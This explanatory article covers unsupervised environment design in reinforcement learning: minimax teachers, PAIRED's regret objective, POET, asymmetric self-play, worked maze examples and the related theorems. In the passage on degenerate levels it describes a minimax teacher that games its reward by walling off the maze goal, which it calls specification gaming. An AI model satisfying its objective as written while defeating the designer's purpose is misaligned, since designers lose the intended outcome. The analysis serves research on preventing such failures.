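# Unsolvable and trivial levels in unsupervised environment design, and the regret-based remedies

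## The basic setup of teacher, student and levels

Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One system, the teacher, builds or picks the environments in which another, the student, trains. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named and formally defined the problem and described how such training goes wrong. Its standard example is a maze that the student must cross to reach a goal. A teacher that earns reward whenever the student fails can wall off the goal instead of building a hard maze. The student then fails every time, so the teacher earns the maximum reward, but the student does not get better at solving mazes.

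Teachers with other rewards can instead drift toward mazes so easy that the student has nothing left to learn from them. Most remedies change the teacher's reward or how it chooses mazes, often using regret, the gap between the best possible return on a maze and the student's return.

### What the student sees, does and predicts

Dennis and colleagues used a 15 × 15 grid with a wall round the edge, which leaves 169 tiles inside. The student observes the direction it is facing but only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid, a limit researchers call partial observability. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which has cameras and sensors but no live picture of the whole city. Such an agent has to use what it saw earlier as well as what it sees now, so the maze students are recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the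 next. The student also cannot tell at the start whether a path to the goal exists.

The student's policy is its rule for acting: given what it has seen so far, the policy assigns a probability to each action. Its return is the reward it collects over an episode, with later reward counting for a little less. Writing r for the reward at each step and γ for a discount factor just below 1, the return from step t is

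R_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + γ²·r_{t+3} + …

γ is 0.995 in the maze experiments. The value estimate is the student's prediction of the return it will get from a given state. In the mazes, a second network produces this estimate.

When an action leads to a higher return than the value estimate predicted, the training algorithm makes that action more likely, and when the return is lower than predicted, it makes the action less likely. When the return matches the prediction, the policy stays roughly the same, which causes much of the trouble with bad levels.

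### Levels as settings of free parameters

In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment comes complete. Dennis and colleagues start from one in which the designer has left some features open. They call it an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP, and write it as a tuple:

⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

A is the set of actions, O the set of observations and S the set of states. T gives the probability of each next state, I determines what the student observes in a state, R gives the reward, and γ is the discount factor. Without Θ, this is the textbook description of a partially observable environment. Θ is the set of free parameters, and the next-state probabilities in T depend on the setting θ as well as on the state and action.

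A level is one such setting, a fully specified environment. In a maze, the level fixes where the goal and obstacles are, while the rules for movement and reward stay the same in every level (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024, *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*). *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang et al., 2023) compares the UPOMDP to a level editor, which the designer supplies and the teacher uses to produce levels. In other environments, θ might be a friction coefficient or the shape of a racing track. The original definition also lets θ change at every time step, so one setting can be a sequence of extra forces on a robot.

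The maze teacher builds a level one object at a time. It places the student, then the goal, and then one block per step for fifty steps. Placing a block on an occupied tile has no effect, so the finished maze may have fewer than fifty blocks.

### The training loop, and why random levels fall short

Designers want a machine to make the levels because they cannot list the right ones themselves. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Nobody knows in advance how the objects will lie, and listing every awkward arrangement would take too long, but a designer can easily specify that each object has a position and leave the positions unspecified.

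The student starts with a random policy, and training then repeats the same steps. The teacher sets θ, the student plays the resulting level, and the training algorithm uses that episode to update the policy. An adaptive teacher also uses information from the episode, such as the student's return, to choose the next levels. Training stops when the policy converges or the allotted compute runs out. The designers then test the student's zero-shot transfer, meaning its performance on levels it has never seen, without further learning.

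"Teacher" is a loose term here, and many papers say "adversary" or "generator" instead. The teacher can be a neural network with its own reward. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that it can also be a plain procedure that generates, scores, replays or mutates levels. The drawback of adapting the levels, in either case, is that the student's experience shifts as the mix of levels changes, as well as when its own policy changes.

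The simplest teacher ignores the student. Domain randomization draws θ uniformly at random, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as the default way to train. It optimizes no objective, so nothing pushes it toward walling off the goal, but it rarely produces structure. If fifty of the 169 tiles are filled with blocks at random, the chance that a given row of thirteen becomes a wall with exactly one gap is less than two in a million. The student therefore learns to sidestep scattered blocks. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, show that such a student cannot find the goal in Four Rooms, a simple test maze of four rooms joined by gaps, because it has not learned to walk around walls. In the original experiments, students trained on random levels never solved the two hardest test mazes, Labyrinth and Maze.

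Random draws also don't adapt to the student's ability. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with eight numbers describing the slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks of each level. They tuned the ranges of these numbers on one robot so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable, but the ranges did not suit the other four. On test terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, domain randomization produced a success rate of 84.5% for the robot used for tuning and between 14.9% and 34.9% for the others.

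When Gilewicz and colleagues shrank every random training level to a tenth of its difficulty, without adapting the levels to the student, success on the Unitree Go1 robot rose from 34.9% to 61.6%. The same change had no effect on Boston Dynamics' Spot. Plain domain randomization never reached the top group of methods on any robot or set of test levels, though no other method reached it on all of them either. Random levels are therefore a weak baseline, but partly because they are too hard too early, so an adaptive teacher has to beat the easier version too.

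### Unsolvable and trivial levels

A degenerate level teaches the student nothing, either because it is unsolvable (no policy can reach the goal) or because it is trivial (the student already reaches the goal easily). Solvability depends only on the level, the student's body and the time allowed. Triviality also depends on the student's current skill, so a maze that taught a beginner a good deal will become trivial after a few thousand updates.

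Every attempt at an unsolvable maze returns 0, so no action does better than any other and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Once the value estimate also falls to 0, it matches the return, and the updates no longer push the policy in any direction. Before then, the level can do some harm. The student sees only a small patch of the maze, so an impossible maze looks much like a solvable one and the value estimate reflects some chance of success. When the return falls short of that estimate, the update penalizes actions that would have been right in another maze.

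Learning also stalls on a trivial maze. The student reaches the goal by much the same short route each time, and the value estimate already predicts the return accurately, so there is very little left to correct. Each episode still takes computing time that could have been used on a better level.

A teacher does not have to be hostile to produce unsolvable or trivial levels. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) recorded how often students solved randomly drawn navigation levels during training. The student solved the median level 99% of the time, but the average success rate was only 69%. Few levels fell in between, because the product p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on a level, averaged only 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a level solved half the time. Roughly seven levels in ten were therefore close to trivial for the student, and it almost never solved most of the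 rest. The success rates alone don't show whether it failed those levels because no path existed or because it was not yet good enough.

Impossible levels are easy to filter out in a grid maze, where an ordinary path search quickly shows whether the goal can be reached. Filtering is much harder when the tasks are richer. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) drew instructions and grid levels independently, so a student could be told to open a red door in a level with no doors. Restricting the instructions to objects that exist helps, but a key may exist and still be out of reach, and they point out that guaranteeing solvability may require solving the problem while generating it. In their main experiments, most random pairs were unsolvable, and students trained by domain randomization solved almost none of the test problems. A solvability check also wouldn't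 remove trivial levels.

The walled-off goal is an example of what AI safety researchers call specification gaming, in which a learner satisfies its objective as written but defeats the designer's purpose. The designer wants levels that improve the student, while the minimax objective rewards the teacher only for lowering the student's return. These aims overlap for a while, because a maze slightly beyond the student's ability does lower its return. An impossible maze lowers it further, and does so every time. It is also easy to build, since a goal in a corner can be walled off with two of the fifty blocks. As Jaques and Dennis write, such a teacher "has succeeded in its task", and a more capable teacher with the same reward would only wall off the goal sooner.

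### Four example levels

Four small mazes will make the later comparisons concrete. The reward rule comes from MiniGrid, a widely used library of grid worlds on which the original experiments drew. According to Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, the documentation page for one of its mazes, the student gets 0 for failure and, for success, 1 minus 0.9 times the share of the allowed steps it has used. With the 250-step limit of the maze experiments, that gives

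return = 1 − 0.9 × (steps / 250)

Reaching the goal on the last step still earns 0.1, so any success scores higher than a failure, and faster successes score higher still. Two agents attempt each maze, a strong one and a weak one that is still near the start of its training.

| Level | Strong agent | Its return | Weak agent | Its return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Trivial | finishes in 10 steps | 0.964 | finishes in 10 steps | 0.964 |
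| (b) Solvable and short | finishes in 25 steps | 0.91 | fails | 0 |
| (c) Solvable and long | finishes in 100 steps | 0.64 | fails | 0 |
| (d) Unsolvable | fails | 0 | fails | 0 |

These returns omit the discount factor, which would lower the 100-step return the most but not change the order. From the weak agent's own results, we can only tell level (a) apart from the others. The agent scores 0 on (b), (c) and (d), although it could learn something from (b) and (c) but never from (d).

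## Unsolvable levels from minimax teachers in mazes and robot control

A minimax teacher earns reward for making the student's return as low as possible. Write U(π, θ) for the return that policy π can expect on level θ. Given the current student π, the teacher looks for

θ* = argmin_θ U(π, θ)

which is the level where that student does worst. The student trains to raise the same quantity, so the two play a zero-sum game, in which the teacher loses whatever the student gains.

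Control engineers used the minimax objective long before anyone generated mazes with it. They wanted controllers that keep working when friction, mass or outside forces differ from the design. They assumed limits on how large those differences could be, but a teacher that can put walls anywhere in a maze has no such limit.

### Minimax rewards for the four example levels

The teacher's reward is the student's return with the sign flipped, so the returns from the four example mazes give these rewards:

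| Level | Teacher's reward against the weak agent | Teacher's reward against the strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Trivial | −0.964 | −0.964 |
| (b) Solvable and short | 0 | −0.91 |
| (c) Solvable and long | 0 | −0.64 |
| (d) Unsolvable | 0 | 0 |

Against the weak agent, the reward discourages the teacher only from choosing (a). The other three levels tie at 0, the maximum, because a maze return is never negative. But if the weak agent reaches the goal of (b) by chance in one attempt out of twenty, the teacher's average reward there falls to about −0.05, while its reward on (d) stays at 0. By the time the student is strong, only (d) still gives the teacher the maximum reward.

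An unsolvable maze paired with any student policy, even an untrained one, is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The teacher already has its maximum reward, and the student gets 0 whatever it does. A minimax teacher may produce some useful levels early on, while it is still exploring, but once it has learned to wall off the goal, it cannot increase its reward by going back to them.

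### Why the worst case stops ranking policies

The objective breaks down from the student's side too. In a minimax game the student is supposed to end up with the policy whose worst result is best:

π* = argmax_π min_θ U(π, θ)

Decision theorists call this rule the maximin principle and credit it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose the set of possible levels includes one unsolvable maze. Every policy scores 0 there, and no policy can score below 0 anywhere, so all policies have the same worst case. Under this rule, a student that solves every solvable maze therefore ties with one that turns in circles.

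If failure can also bring a penalty, maximin may rank the useless policy above a useful one. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two levels. Policy A scores 0 on both levels. Policy B scores 100 on the first level, which counts as a success, and −1 on the second, where neither policy succeeds. Maximin picks A because its worst score is 0 and B's is −1. Choosing A gives up a certain success on the first level to save one point on the second. Rewards in robot simulations often include penalties for falling over or for motor effort.

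### The minimax baseline in mazes

Dennis and colleagues tested a minimax teacher as a baseline on their usual mazes. They built it from PAIRED, their regret-based method, in which a second student, the antagonist, plays the same levels. They removed the antagonist and rewarded the teacher with the negative of the remaining student's average return. They also ran a population version with three teachers and three students, drawing one of each for every episode.

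During training they recorded the length of the shortest path from start to goal in each generated maze, counting it as zero when no path existed. They also recorded this length for the mazes the student solved. On the second measure, both minimax versions ended up close to domain randomization, so adding more teachers and students did not help. The mazes that PAIRED students solved kept getting longer.

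The zero-shot transfer tests used ten attempts for each of five training runs. Minimax students solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and Maze in none, while PAIRED students solved Labyrinth in 40% and Maze in 18%. Minimax students also did clearly worse than the others on a test with fifty scattered blocks, which Dennis and colleagues had expected to be easy for every method. The researchers did not report transfer results for the population version.

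These numbers fit the argument about unsolvable levels but support it only indirectly. The average path length counts impossible mazes as zero, so it can't distinguish a teacher that blocks half its mazes from one that makes all of them short. The 10% on Labyrinth is five successes in fifty attempts, too few to call a real improvement on the zero from random levels.

The choice of settings may also have hurt the minimax baseline. Dennis and colleagues tuned PAIRED and the minimax teacher over the same options, but for the transfer tests they first kept only those that gave the teacher the highest reward. In PAIRED, a high teacher reward means a large gap between the two students, whereas for a minimax teacher it means that the student failed as often as possible. This step therefore probably favoured the minimax runs with the most unsolvable mazes. They then chose among the remaining settings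 by testing students on a separate set of mazes, which would have partly corrected this bias.

### The hopper experiment

A second experiment shows the collapse more directly, because the teacher's power changes during training. The student controls the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the teacher adds a torque (twisting force) to each joint at every time step. A level is therefore a sequence of torques. The teacher observes only the time step, so it can't react to what the robot does.

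Dennis and colleagues first trained the student for 100 iterations with no teacher. They then let the teacher apply torques of up to a tenth of the student's strength and raised this limit to full strength over 300 iterations. Once the limit reached full strength, the minimax teacher drove the student's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. When they later varied the robot's mass and friction, the student trained by the minimax teacher did badly. A PAIRED teacher with the same torques available kept the task feasible.

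This result is unsurprising. If the teacher pushes a joint one way with as much torque as the student's motor can produce, the student can at best cancel the push, with no torque left to move the joint the other way. The experiment shows only that this student stopped earning reward. Another policy might have coped with the torques the teacher chose, but the effect on training is the same either way.

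### Limits on the teacher's strength

The obvious fix is to stop raising the limit before the task becomes impossible. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained five simulated robots this way in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Their teacher, which they call an adversary, applies forces at chosen points on the robot's body, such as the hopper's foot, and receives the negative of the student's reward. The student learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed student, and the cycle repeats.

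When the maximum force is zero, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the maximum grows, the student trains on worse and worse cases, and Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. They note that an unreasonably strong adversary "can always prevent the protagonist [the student] from achieving the task".

Below that point, the method worked well. Pinto and colleagues trained fifty policies per robot from different random starts. On four of the five robots, students trained against the adversary earned more reward on average than students trained without one, even in tests with no disturbance. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was easy enough for both methods to do well. The students trained against the adversary also coped better when the masses and friction in the test differed from those in training.

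The drawback is that someone has to find the right maximum force for each robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) used a maximum of 1.0 for the hopper but 0.0005 for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, because larger forces made the student's policy collapse completely. Raising the force gradually makes the early stages easier, but someone still has to choose where to stop. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), which trains drones to avoid conflicts with one another, the disturbance grows in fixed steps up to a maximum that the designer sets in advance.

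*Learning to Design Games* (2017) describes a maze teacher that tries to make an agent take as many steps as possible from one corner of a grid to the opposite one. In one version the walls are soft, so each cell blocks the agent only with some probability. These probabilities must add up to 1 over the grid, and none may exceed 0.5, so the teacher can slow the agent down but can't seal off the goal. It also can't build a solid wall, so the agent never has to learn to walk around one.

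A single limit on disturbance strength can also be too high in one part of a task and too low in another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance makes crossing the bridge almost impossible, however long the agent trains. If the limit is low enough for the bridge, the agent learns very little elsewhere.

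They therefore let the strength vary from state to state, subject to a condition on what the best possible policy could still earn:

best return under the disturbance ≥ worst + α × (normal − worst)

"Normal" is the best return with no disturbance, "worst" is the best return against the strongest disturbance allowed, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the normal return is 0.9, the worst is 0 and α is 0.3, the student must still be able to earn at least 0.27. In practice, a neural network estimates these returns and sets the disturbance strength accordingly. Policies trained with intermediate values of α withstood a wider range of disturbances than policies trained with a fixed or random strength, and they still performed well without disturbance.

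The designer's limit still matters, though. Schott and colleagues show that if the strongest disturbances can remove all reward everywhere, their condition ranks actions just as they would be ranked with no disturbance. The student then learns to recover from disturbances on its usual route but has no reason to take a safer one. It learns to prefer safer routes only if the strongest disturbance allowed does more damage in some places than in others, which depends on a sensible overall maximum.

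### Score thresholds in POET

Another approach generates new levels freely and discards the bad ones. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* to train a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET keeps a population of terrains, up to twenty in the main runs, each with its own agent. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. A terrain counts as solved when its agent reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

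New terrains are random mutations of old ones:

1. A terrain may produce offspring once its own agent scores at least 200 on it.
2. POET generates up to 512 offspring and tests an agent on each.
3. It discards offspring on which the agent scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
4. If too many remain, it admits the ones with the lowest scores first.

POET also tries agents out on one another's terrains and replaces an agent when a visitor does better.

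The thresholds worked for the walker. When Wang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on three of the terrains that POET had created and solved, the best scores from five attempts at each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These agents had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. POET's success also depended on exchanging agents between terrains, without which it solved none of the terrains in the hardest class.

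An agent that scores 50 has made some progress, but the terrain may still be unsolvable. For example, an agent could pass the test on a course with an impossible gap near the end. Since every terrain has its own agent, such a mistake would mostly waste one place in the population until POET removed the terrain because of its age.

POET's larger drawbacks are computing time and hand-tuning. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and Dennis and colleagues object that POET generates and tests many terrains only to discard them. The thresholds also depend on the walker's reward. *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020) explains that this reward is continuous, so a score between failure and success reflects partial progress. In the mazes, by contrast, a student that almost reaches the goal gets the same 0 as one that never moves.

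Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022), in *Watts*, tried the same kind of filter on mazes, keeping levels on which the agent scored between 0.1 and 0.9. After 10,000 rounds, only one proposed level in 800 had passed, and nearly all the others had failed for being too hard. The four example levels show why so few pass, since with the weak agent this filter would reject all of them, (b), (c) and (d) for scoring 0 and (a) for scoring 0.964.

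Training could stall even with the walker. In one test by Dharna and colleagues, an agent with no randomness in its actions quickly scored above the upper threshold on flat ground but barely reached the lower one on anything harder. POET then stopped adding difficult terrain. Agents with some randomness did not have this problem.

Dharna and colleagues also dispute the description of POET as a minimax method, which Dennis and colleagues had used to justify their population baseline. Dharna and colleagues have the better case, because POET mutates terrains at random and filters them with thresholds, and only its final preference for low-scoring offspring resembles a minimax teacher. The population baseline has no thresholds. Its poor results in mazes therefore show that using a population doesn't fix the minimax objective, but they are weak evidence about POET itself.

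### Asymmetric self-play

A proposer that has to do each task before setting it can't easily set an impossible one. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) built a method on this idea in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. After Alice acts for a while and stops, Bob must either repeat the task, going from her starting state to her final one, or reverse it by returning to where she began.

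Let t_A and t_B be the number of steps that Alice and Bob take, and c a scaling constant. Their rewards are

R_B = −c × t_B

R_A = c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

The two share a step limit, t_max. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps left, t_max − t_A. Alice therefore gains when Bob fails, but she gains less the longer the task takes her, so she does best with the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. With a limit of 80 steps, a ten-step task that Bob fails earns Alice 60c, and a thirty-step task that he fails earns her 20c. A task that Bob completes as quickly as Alice earns her nothing.

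The same formula handles tasks that are impossible only because time runs out. When Bob fails, Alice gets a reward only if t_A is less than half of t_max, which leaves Bob enough steps to copy her actions exactly. In the repeat version with a predictable environment, the formula therefore rewards Alice for Bob's failure only on solvable tasks.

In a small grid world with a light switch, a key and a locked door, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that Bob learned the final task much faster with this preparation. Alice's tasks involved one object at first and two or three later. When Alice acted at random, the tasks never involved more than one object. In another test, where a simulated worm collects apples, self-play brought rewards sooner but reached about the same final level as an existing exploration method.

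The guarantee holds only where the environment can return to its starting state or where Bob can undo Alice's actions. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to leave a valley, rolling down is much easier than climbing, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version. Alice also can't change the environment itself, for example by building a different maze. Dennis and colleagues point out that this method creates new tasks inside an existing world, whereas a maze teacher creates new worlds.

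### When worst-case training is the right aim

Without level (d), the worst case in the examples is 0.64 for the strong agent and 0 for the weak one, so the maximin rule ranks them correctly. Worst-case training makes sense when the designer can state the limits of what the student will face and every level within those limits is solvable. A walking robot that must handle any floor from carpet to ice is a good candidate, provided it can physically walk on the ice. Its designer may care more about a guaranteed minimum than a high average.

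*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) meets these conditions by restricting how the teacher builds levels. A language model writes both the levels and the policies as computer programs. The teacher proposes several changes to the latest level and makes a minimax choice, keeping the change on which the current mixture of policies succeeds least often. It must build levels from prepared functions that ensure feasibility, and the system rejects any level that breaks the functions' rules before testing a policy on it. Over training, the mazes grew from empty rooms into layouts with several locked doors and keys, and the final policies solved three standard maze tests every time.

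Even when every level is solvable, the hardest one can be a poor place to start learning, because a beginner that always fails it learns as little as it would from an impossible level. When Sygkounas and colleagues asked the language model to write a policy directly for the hardest level in each domain, it consistently failed. Their teacher avoids this mainly by changing the previous level a little at a time, so the difficulty rises in steps. The minimax objective alone would immediately select the hardest level available. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest minimax regret as a more principled way to control difficulty than hand-written rules for each domain.

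## PAIRED in mazes and the regret objective

Regret is the return a policy gives up on a level compared with the best policy for that level. If π*_θ is the best policy on level θ, then

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

Regret can't be negative, because no policy beats the best one. On an unsolvable maze, even the best policy scores 0, so every student's regret is 0. Regret is also 0 on a trivial maze, because the student already matches the best policy. A teacher whose reward is the student's regret therefore gets no reward from either type of maze, and the designer doesn't have to work out a safe limit on walls or torques.

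A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

π_MMR = argmin_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

Calculating regret requires the best possible return on each level. A path search could find that return for a grid maze, but *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* points out that the best policy for a level is generally unavailable. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a second student to estimate the best possible return.

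### How PAIRED works

PAIRED stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three neural networks, all of which start out random. The protagonist is the student that the designer wants to train. The antagonist is a second student, and its return stands in for the best possible one. The teacher builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The teacher builds a level.
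2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on that level, separately.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's to estimate the regret.
4. The training algorithm updates the teacher and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it.

Writing π_A for the antagonist and π_P for the protagonist, the estimate is

regret ≈ U(π_A, θ) − U(π_P, θ)

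The students navigate the maze separately, so neither affects the other's return. On a given level, the protagonist can shrink the gap between their returns, and the antagonist can widen it, only by doing better itself. Both are therefore learning to reach the goal. They are opponents only because the teacher gains from levels where the antagonist does well and the protagonist does not.

In practice, Dennis and colleagues use the antagonist's best episode and the protagonist's average:

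regret ≈ (highest antagonist return) − (mean protagonist return)

The PAIRED paper reports that using the antagonist's best return instead of its average made the teacher's reward less noisy and higher for hard but solvable levels. A single success by the antagonist proves that a maze has a solution, but averaging over several attempts would mostly hide that success.

This version also gives a positive score when the two students are equally good. Suppose each student plays a maze four times, solves it with probability 1/2 each time, and scores 1 for a success. The antagonist has a 15/16 chance of succeeding at least once, so its best episode averages about 0.94, while the protagonist's mean averages 0.5. The teacher's score is therefore about 0.44. If a perfect policy always succeeds, the true regret is 0.5, so this estimate is much closer than the 0 that comparing averages would give. If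 both students always fail or both always succeed, the score is still 0.

The published algorithm trains the two students on regret, but Dennis and colleagues also tried training them on the ordinary maze reward. In the regret version, they subtracted the other student's best return from each student's reward in small amounts spread over the steps of the episode. Subtracting it all at the end would often have punished the student for reaching the goal. Students trained on the ordinary reward learned to solve longer mazes. The researchers suspect that regret is too noisy because it varies with the other student's luck, which the student can't see or control.

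### Scores for the four example levels

Take the strong agent from the four example mazes as the antagonist and the weak agent as the protagonist. The teacher's reward is then the difference between their returns:

| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Trivial | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 |
| (b) Solvable and short | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| (c) Solvable and long | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
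| (d) Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax teacher facing the same weak agent earns equal rewards on (b), (c) and (d). The PAIRED teacher earns most on (b), the easiest level that the protagonist fails. Once the protagonist can finish (b) in 25 steps, the teacher earns nothing on (b), and (c) becomes its best choice. Jaques and Dennis use this argument to explain why regret should produce a curriculum, a sequence of levels that gets harder as the protagonist improves.

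The order depends on the bonus for finishing quickly. If every success were worth 1, levels (b) and (c) would tie, and the teacher would gain nothing by starting with the shorter one. Discounting has a similar effect because it lowers the value of later rewards.

The scores also depend on the antagonist outperforming the protagonist. If the weak agent fills both roles, all four levels score 0. Both students start out random, so the first differences between them arise by chance, when one reaches a goal that the other misses. For this to happen, the teacher must build some solvable mazes before it has learned anything.

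Regret removes the reward for impossible mazes, but it gives no guidance to a teacher that builds almost nothing else. Dennis and colleagues ran into this problem with another teacher design, which moved through the grid tile by tile and chose whether to place the student, the goal, a block or nothing at each one. The mazes that students solved had an average length of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual design. The researchers think that an untrained teacher of this kind produced more impossible mazes, so neither student learned and the teacher received no regret signal to improve on.

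### Three teachers as decision rules

Decision theorists have long studied how to choose when nobody knows the probabilities of the possible situations. They call these decisions under ignorance. A student's policy is such a choice, because the designer doesn't know which levels the student will face. Dennis and colleagues match each teacher to a classic rule:

| Teacher | Rule | Who proposed it | Policy the rule selects |
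|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Insufficient reason | Pierre-Simon Laplace | highest average return, with all levels equally likely |
| Minimax | Maximin | Abraham Wald | highest worst-case return |
| PAIRED | Minimax regret | Leonard Savage | smallest worst-case regret |

The earlier example with two policies and two levels shows how the rules differ. The best available return is 100 on level 1 and 0 on level 2, which gives these regrets:

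| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Worst return | Regret on level 1 | Regret on level 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Maximin picks A because A has the higher worst-case return. Minimax regret picks B because B gives up only one point on level 2, while A gives up a hundred on level 1. The principle of insufficient reason also picks B, whose average return is 49.5.

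A second example separates minimax regret from insufficient reason. There are five levels, and a score of 75 or more is a success. An all-rounder policy scores 75 on every level. Five specialist policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, and each has a different weak level. A specialist averages 80, so any specialist is better than the all-rounder under insufficient reason. The all-rounder's regret is 25 on every level, while a specialist's regret is 100 on its weak level, so the all-rounder is best under minimax regret. Changing the level probabilities can't give the all-rounder the highest average, because at least one specialist will always average 80 or more.

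Whether the all-rounder is better depends on the application. A designer who wants the most points would choose a specialist, but one who needs a robot to work in all five warehouses would choose the all-rounder.

Dennis and colleagues also prove a more general link between teachers and decision rules. By their definition, one policy totally dominates another if its worst return on any level is higher than the other's best. If a ranking of a finite set of policies never puts a totally dominated policy above the one that dominates it, and treats policies with the same certain outcome as equal, then there is a teacher under which average returns give the same ranking, as long as the teacher can choose a different mix of levels for each policy. Choosing a teacher therefore amounts to choosing a decision rule. The proof shows only that such a teacher exists, and training against a learned teacher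 may still fail to find the policy that the rule would select.

### When minimax regret guarantees success

The first theorem in the PAIRED paper gives conditions under which a minimax regret policy solves every level that can be solved. Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest returns for a success, and F_min and F_max the lowest and highest for a failure. The conditions are:

- Every success scores higher than every failure: F_max < S_min.
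- Successes differ from one another by less than the gap between success and failure: S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max.
- Failures also differ by less than that gap: F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

To prove this, call the gap C = S_min − F_max, and take the policy in the last condition. It succeeds on every solvable level, so its regret there is at most S_max − S_min, which is less than C. Every policy fails on an unsolvable level, so this policy's regret there is at most F_max − F_min, which is also less than C. Its largest regret is therefore below C. Any policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C on that level, so it can't be the minimax regret policy.

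The payoff example meets these conditions. Its only success is worth 100 and its failures are worth 0 or −1, so success and failure differ by at least 100, while payoffs within either group differ by at most 1.

The maze experiments don't meet these conditions. The reward for a success ranges from 0.1, on the last allowed step, to almost 1, and a failure gets 0. Successes therefore differ by up to about 0.9, while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only 0.1. Failing the long maze (c) gives a regret of 0.64, but so does taking about 178 unnecessary steps in a short maze. Minimax regret could therefore rank a policy that fails some long mazes above one that solves every maze but takes many unnecessary steps. To satisfy the condition, the designer would have to reduce the penalty for slowness until even the slowest success received more than half the maximum reward. A smaller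 penalty would still make the teacher prefer short levels.

The last condition is also hard to meet. A student that sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the maze has to explore dead ends, and there may be no single policy that reaches the goal of every solvable maze within 250 steps.

The proof also assumes that a policy either solves a level or fails it, but the students in these experiments choose their actions with some probability. Suppose a policy picks one of the five specialists at random for each episode. It averages 80 on every level, so its regret is 20 everywhere, compared with 25 for the all-rounder. If regret is measured by average returns, the minimax regret choice is now the random policy, which fails one time in five on every level. The argument behind the theorem still limits how often such a policy can fail a solvable level. The limit is the larger of the two within-group differences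 divided by the gap, which is 25/75, or one third, in this example.

### What equilibrium guarantees

The second theorem connects this decision rule to PAIRED's training game. Suppose the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium where the antagonist and the teacher are also jointly a best response to the protagonist, meaning they couldn't gain even if both changed at once. Then the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy.

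To prove this, Dennis and colleagues treat the teacher and the antagonist as one player who chooses both a level and a policy for that level. This player gains the regret and the protagonist loses it, so the game is zero-sum. At equilibrium, each side's strategy minimizes the most that the other side can gain, so the protagonist's strategy minimizes its largest regret.

The result depends mainly on the assumption about joint changes, because an ordinary Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from one player changing alone. Suppose that the two students are identical and can solve only nearly empty mazes, and that the teacher builds an unsolvable one. If regret is measured by average returns, the teacher earns 0 on any maze, because identical students always tie. Neither student can gain by changing its policy either, since no policy solves this maze. All three are therefore in equilibrium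 on an unsolvable level, the same kind that a minimax teacher gets stuck on. The teacher and the antagonist could both gain by changing together, with the teacher building a solvable maze and the antagonist learning to solve it. However, training updates them separately, and nothing ensures that they find such a change.

Without this assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove the weaker result that at equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist's policy and bring the regret to 0, so the regret at equilibrium can't be positive. The teacher has already chosen the level with the most regret, so no other level has positive regret either. This guarantee is less useful when the antagonist is weak. With the two beginners in the example above, it holds even though the protagonist can't solve an ordinary maze.

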